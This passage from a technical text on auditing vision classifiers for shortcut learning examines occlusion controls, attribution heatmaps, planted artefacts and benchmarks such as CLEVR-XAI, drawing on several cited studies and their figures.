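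For example, replacing the tag might lower the "horse" score by 1.6 points on average, and replacing a patch in the opposite corner might lower it by 0.3. The tag's effect is then 1.3 points. The control patch should have the same size and filling as the tag's replacement and should not touch the horse. The analyst should also count the photographs that lose their label, because a drop of 1.3 points may change many decisions or none. A useful second control is to replace the tag's corner in photographs without a tag, which shows whether the grass there matters.

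*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control is necessary. The researchers trained networks on deliberately skewed data from five datasets. In one, Waterbirds, 98 per cent of the land birds appeared in front of land and 98 per cent of the water birds in front of water. They divided each test image into 256 squares and used heatmaps to find two kinds of square. "Shortcut" squares linked the network to another network trained to recognise the background, and "task" squares linked it to one trained on balanced data. They then hid 32 shortcut squares, 32 task squares, or 32 squares chosen at random from outside the main shortcut areas. The table gives the change in accuracy for ResNet-50, in percentage points.

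| Dataset | Shortcut squares hidden | Task squares hidden | Random squares hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Chest X-rays | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Lymph node tissue | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |

On Waterbirds, the task squares clearly mattered more than random ones. On lymph node tissue, the drop of 6.2 points for task squares was only slightly larger than the 5.9 points for random squares. On a fourth dataset, of skin lesions, random squares reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than task squares did, by 3.6 points against 2.5.

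With the shortcut squares hidden, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of Waterbirds images grew by 1.7 points. This is only weak evidence that the network ignores the background. The 32 squares cover just an eighth of the image, and the background surrounds the bird, so most of the background was still visible.

#### What fills the gap

The filling can distort the measured effect in either direction. A black rectangle over a copyright tag adds four sharp edges that no training photograph had, which could exaggerate the tag's effect. A light blur may leave a smear that still resembles lettering, which could hide the effect. Arras and colleagues raise this objection to all tests that delete pixels, since the altered images lie outside the network's training data. When Achara and colleagues repeated their test with a finer grid of 3,136 squares, random masks sometimes caused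 larger drops, and they suspect this problem was the cause.

For a small tag on grass, the best filling is probably more grass. For larger regions, the analyst can use at least two fillings and check whether the conclusion stays the same. The control region has to receive the same filling, so that subtracting its result removes at least part of the filling's effect.

Another option is to leave the image intact and change the network's internal features. Achara and colleagues weakened the features at shortcut locations and strengthened those at task locations. For a vision transformer on Waterbirds, this reduced the gap between the best and worst groups by 9.7 points, while weakening features at shuffled locations increased it by 7.1 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the shuffled version only weakened features. Changes based on maps averaged over groups of similar images worked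 better than changes based on a single map for the whole dataset, which suggests that the single map had mixed several patterns.

### Evidence spread over the whole frame

Some of the evidence a classifier uses can't be removed by cutting out one region. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that separate genuine photographs in product reviews from AI-generated ones. Generators leave statistical traces across the entire picture, so a heatmap that outlines an object may have little to do with the evidence the detector used.

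The study, from July 2026, tested 15 attribution methods by blurring regions in order of relevance, recording the average drop in the detector's score, and subtracting the drop for a random map. One test set had 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area, and the other had 60 entirely generated images. For the edited photographs, the team also measured how well each map matched the area the tool had been asked to change.

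| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated images | Match with the edited area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| The team's combination of region maps | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 |
| A blob in the centre of the image | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
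| Random map | – | – | 0.170 |

Twelve of the 15 methods clearly beat the random map on edited photographs and eight did on generated images, but no variant of Grad-CAM did so on either. A map can match the edited area without showing what evidence the detector used. The central blob, which ignores the detector, matched the edited areas almost as well as the best map, yet blurring the centre of a generated image affected the score less than blurring random regions.

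The results also depended on the detector and on how the deleted regions were filled. An earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on it. This detector reacted so little to the edits that there was hardly anything for a heatmap to explain. Filling the deleted regions with the average colour instead of a blur also reversed whether the team's region-based maps had an advantage or a disadvantage on this detector. The team did not repeat this comparison on the better detector, so the ranking in the table applies only to blurring.

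The team found the most serious flaw in these detectors without a heatmap. The genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. A detector trained on them had an average precision of 0.9999 on held-out images, but this fell to 0.7254 when the team converted the generated test images to WebP. Retraining with the generated images converted seemed to fix the problem, but the new detector caught only 24.7 per cent of generated images in their original format, apparently because it had learned to recognise the conversion. Giving both classes the same final conversion worked much better. Compression traces cover the whole frame, so a mean heatmap would not have revealed the flaw as a bright corner.

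### Predicting losses on changed data

A summary is more credible if it predicts how a classifier will fail on new data. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, tested such predictions on networks that learn from images without task labels. Developers build classifiers on these networks, so a flaw in one network can spread to many applications. The paper's preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), gives detailed figures.

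The clearest case is a simple program that finds defects in manufactured products. It compares each picture with pictures of faultless products and raises an alarm if the distance is large. The team used a version of LRP that divides relevance among spatial frequencies as well as pixels, and averaged the results over all defective test images. Much of the evidence came from high frequencies, which capture very fine detail, including detail in the irrelevant background.

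This suggested that the program would fail if the fine detail disappeared. The team therefore switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smooths them first. The share of defects that the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, and its F1 score, which counts both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Results from two variants of the program support the explanation. Performance fell even more in the variant that gives more weight to many small differences, and less in the one that concentrates on a few large differences.

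CLIP is a network that learned to match images with texts. Heatmaps for pairs of garbage truck pictures showed that a logo in the corner made CLIP score them as similar. Adding the logo to every image reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier of eight kinds of truck from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the logo covering some of each picture, but probably not all of it, because a network trained with labels was generally more stable under such changes.

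Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, reacted to people in pictures of fish. When the team kept only the pictures with people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent for Barlow Twins.

In a medical example, heatmaps were more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting it. A classifier for COVID-19, built on a network pretrained on X-rays, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. It classified every image from one source correctly, but reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative cases from the other. Heatmaps of pairs of positive X-rays highlighted written annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that reliance on text made positive and negative images from the second source hard to separate. Comparing error rates between the two sources would have revealed the failure without heatmaps, but this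 requires knowing where each image came from.

The team chose each change after seeing what the heatmaps highlighted, so these tests confirm particular suspicions but do not show how many other flaws the heatmaps missed.

### Planted artefacts

Researchers can test what an attribution method misses or wrongly highlights by training a network to rely on an artefact they have added to the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

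To check that each network had learned the cue, they then added it to images of other classes and counted how many the network reclassified as the class that had carried the cue in training. This is a dataset-wide version of pasting the copyright tag on a car. A network counted as relying on the cue if it reclassified more than 85 per cent of the images, and as normal if it reclassified fewer than 10 per cent for every cue.

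#### False alarms

The team gave images with the tag to both kinds of network. They compared the resulting heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. A good attribution method should score high for the network that relies on the tag and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
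|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. On the dog photographs, the two kinds of network were almost impossible to tell apart, and the plain gradient map looked more like the ideal for the network that did not use the tag. Averaging thousands of such heatmaps could therefore produce a bright tag for a classifier that ignores it, which is the systematic error $b_p$. The study did not test LRP, whose error may be larger or smaller.

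#### Cues the analyst does not know about

An analyst who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. On such images, the heatmaps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert anyone. That conclusion is strong for the lower values, which mean weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. Comparing two normal networks would show how much heatmaps differ anyway.

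They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants knew about possible cues. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures a network's response to a concept chosen by the user.

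Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. For each of three artefacts, they trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained another program to tell the two kinds apart, using heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. It was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 84 to 90 per cent on images from the affected class that did not contain the artefact.

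They also criticise the similarity index. In a constructed example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. High values like those in the table above may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

However, the reply does not solve the problem for an analyst with one classifier and an unknown artefact, because the team trained the program on 140 networks whose status they knew and used the same artefact in training and testing.

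#### Varying the amount of reliance

A more demanding test varies how often an artefact appears in the training data and checks whether the summary changes accordingly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained networks on pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a small patch included at varying frequency, then added the patch to pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger fraction of the most salient pixels fell inside the patch.

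In a 2025 study of ranked regions, Achara and colleagues varied how closely blond hair was associated with being female in face photographs, and a lung condition with sex in chest X-rays. The classifiers' region rankings correlated strongly with those of a network that recognises sex when only 0.5 per cent of the training images broke the pattern. As exceptions became more common, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

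Sex remained easy to predict from the networks' internal features throughout. For ResNet-50 and faces, a simple classifier using these features scored 0.982 with the strongest skew and 0.972 with balanced data (chance is 0.5). The regional summary therefore tracked the network's reliance on the cue better than testing what information the network contained.

The team calculated significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. Shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent, but Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth, so the test probably overstates certainty. The intervals they computed separately by resampling images avoid this problem.

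### Scenes with known answers

Planted artefacts show whether a heatmap marks one cue. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, tests whether heatmaps put relevance on the right object among several. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. Each of its 39,761 simple questions, such as the colour of a particular sphere, depends on only one object. The network under test answered 98.2 per cent of these correctly.

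The first score in the table is the relevance share of the target object. The second is the fraction of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where $n$ is the object's size in pixels.

| Method | Relevance share of the object | Top pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
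| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With LRP, 96 per cent of the relevance fell on some object, so most of the relevance that missed the target fell on other objects rather than the background. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps did better on objects of more than 1,000 pixels, but their share was still only 0.29.

Arras and colleagues chose the settings that matched the known answers, so the scores are for each method at its best. With a black baseline instead of an average colour, the share for integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27. The basic LRP rule also performed very poorly when used in every layer. An analyst who uses LRP with untested settings cannot assume a share of 0.85.

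Even here, the correct answer is partly an assumption. The network could use an object's shadow to recognise its shape, and the benchmark would count relevance on the shadow as an error. To check this, the team separately examined questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The share for LRP was 0.87, so the assumption seems to hold well for this network.

### The circular use of bounding boxes

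On real photographs, researchers use the share of relevance inside an object's box to judge either heatmaps or classifiers. Those who compare attribution methods assume that the classifier relies on the object, and take a high share as a sign of a good heatmap. Others assume that the heatmaps are correct and compare classifiers, taking a high share as a sign of a good classifier. Researchers can't tell from a low share alone whether the heatmap is bad or the classifier uses the background.

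Choosing attribution methods by localisation favours those that hide Clever Hans behaviour. Suppose a classifier of horse images takes 45 per cent of its evidence from copyright tags and hurdles. A method that puts 55 per cent of the relevance inside the horses' boxes is then right, but an analyst who values localisation will prefer one that puts 85 per cent there and will report that the classifier relies mostly on the horse.

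Arras and colleagues reject box-based tests on ordinary photographs because a classifier's evidence may not be on the object. Classifiers have failed to recognise cows on a beach and have detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Simple maps can also score well without any information about the classifier. In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, a map of the image's edges had its peak inside the edited area in 65 per cent of the photographs, compared with 60.5 per cent for the best attribution method that gave usable maps for all 200.

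To avoid circular reasoning, the analyst needs information that doesn't come from the object's bounding box. The analyst can choose the attribution method and its settings by testing them on scenes with known answers or networks with planted artefacts, then keep them fixed when comparing classifiers. Editing the photographs provides a separate check. If a classifier uses little context, changing the background should rarely change its predictions.

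### Randomising the weights

A heatmap must at least depend on what the network has learned. To check this, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the heatmaps and compares them with the originals. If the two sets look much the same, the heatmaps mostly reflect the image or the attribution method. A related test is to retrain the network on randomly assigned labels.

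The same check works for a mean heatmap. If a corner is just as bright after randomisation, its brightness is no evidence that the trained classifier uses it. If the corner goes dark, the heatmap passes the check, but it may still overstate the corner's importance or mark the wrong part of it.

Arras and colleagues found that passing the check is weak evidence of accuracy. In an earlier study, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, but on CLEVR-XAI guided backpropagation did better than both. They suspect that a network with random weights is too different from the trained one for a fine comparison of methods.

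The two results are compatible, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still be too coarse to find a small object. The planted tags also give some support to the warning about guided backpropagation. Of the four methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap whether or not the network relied on the tag.
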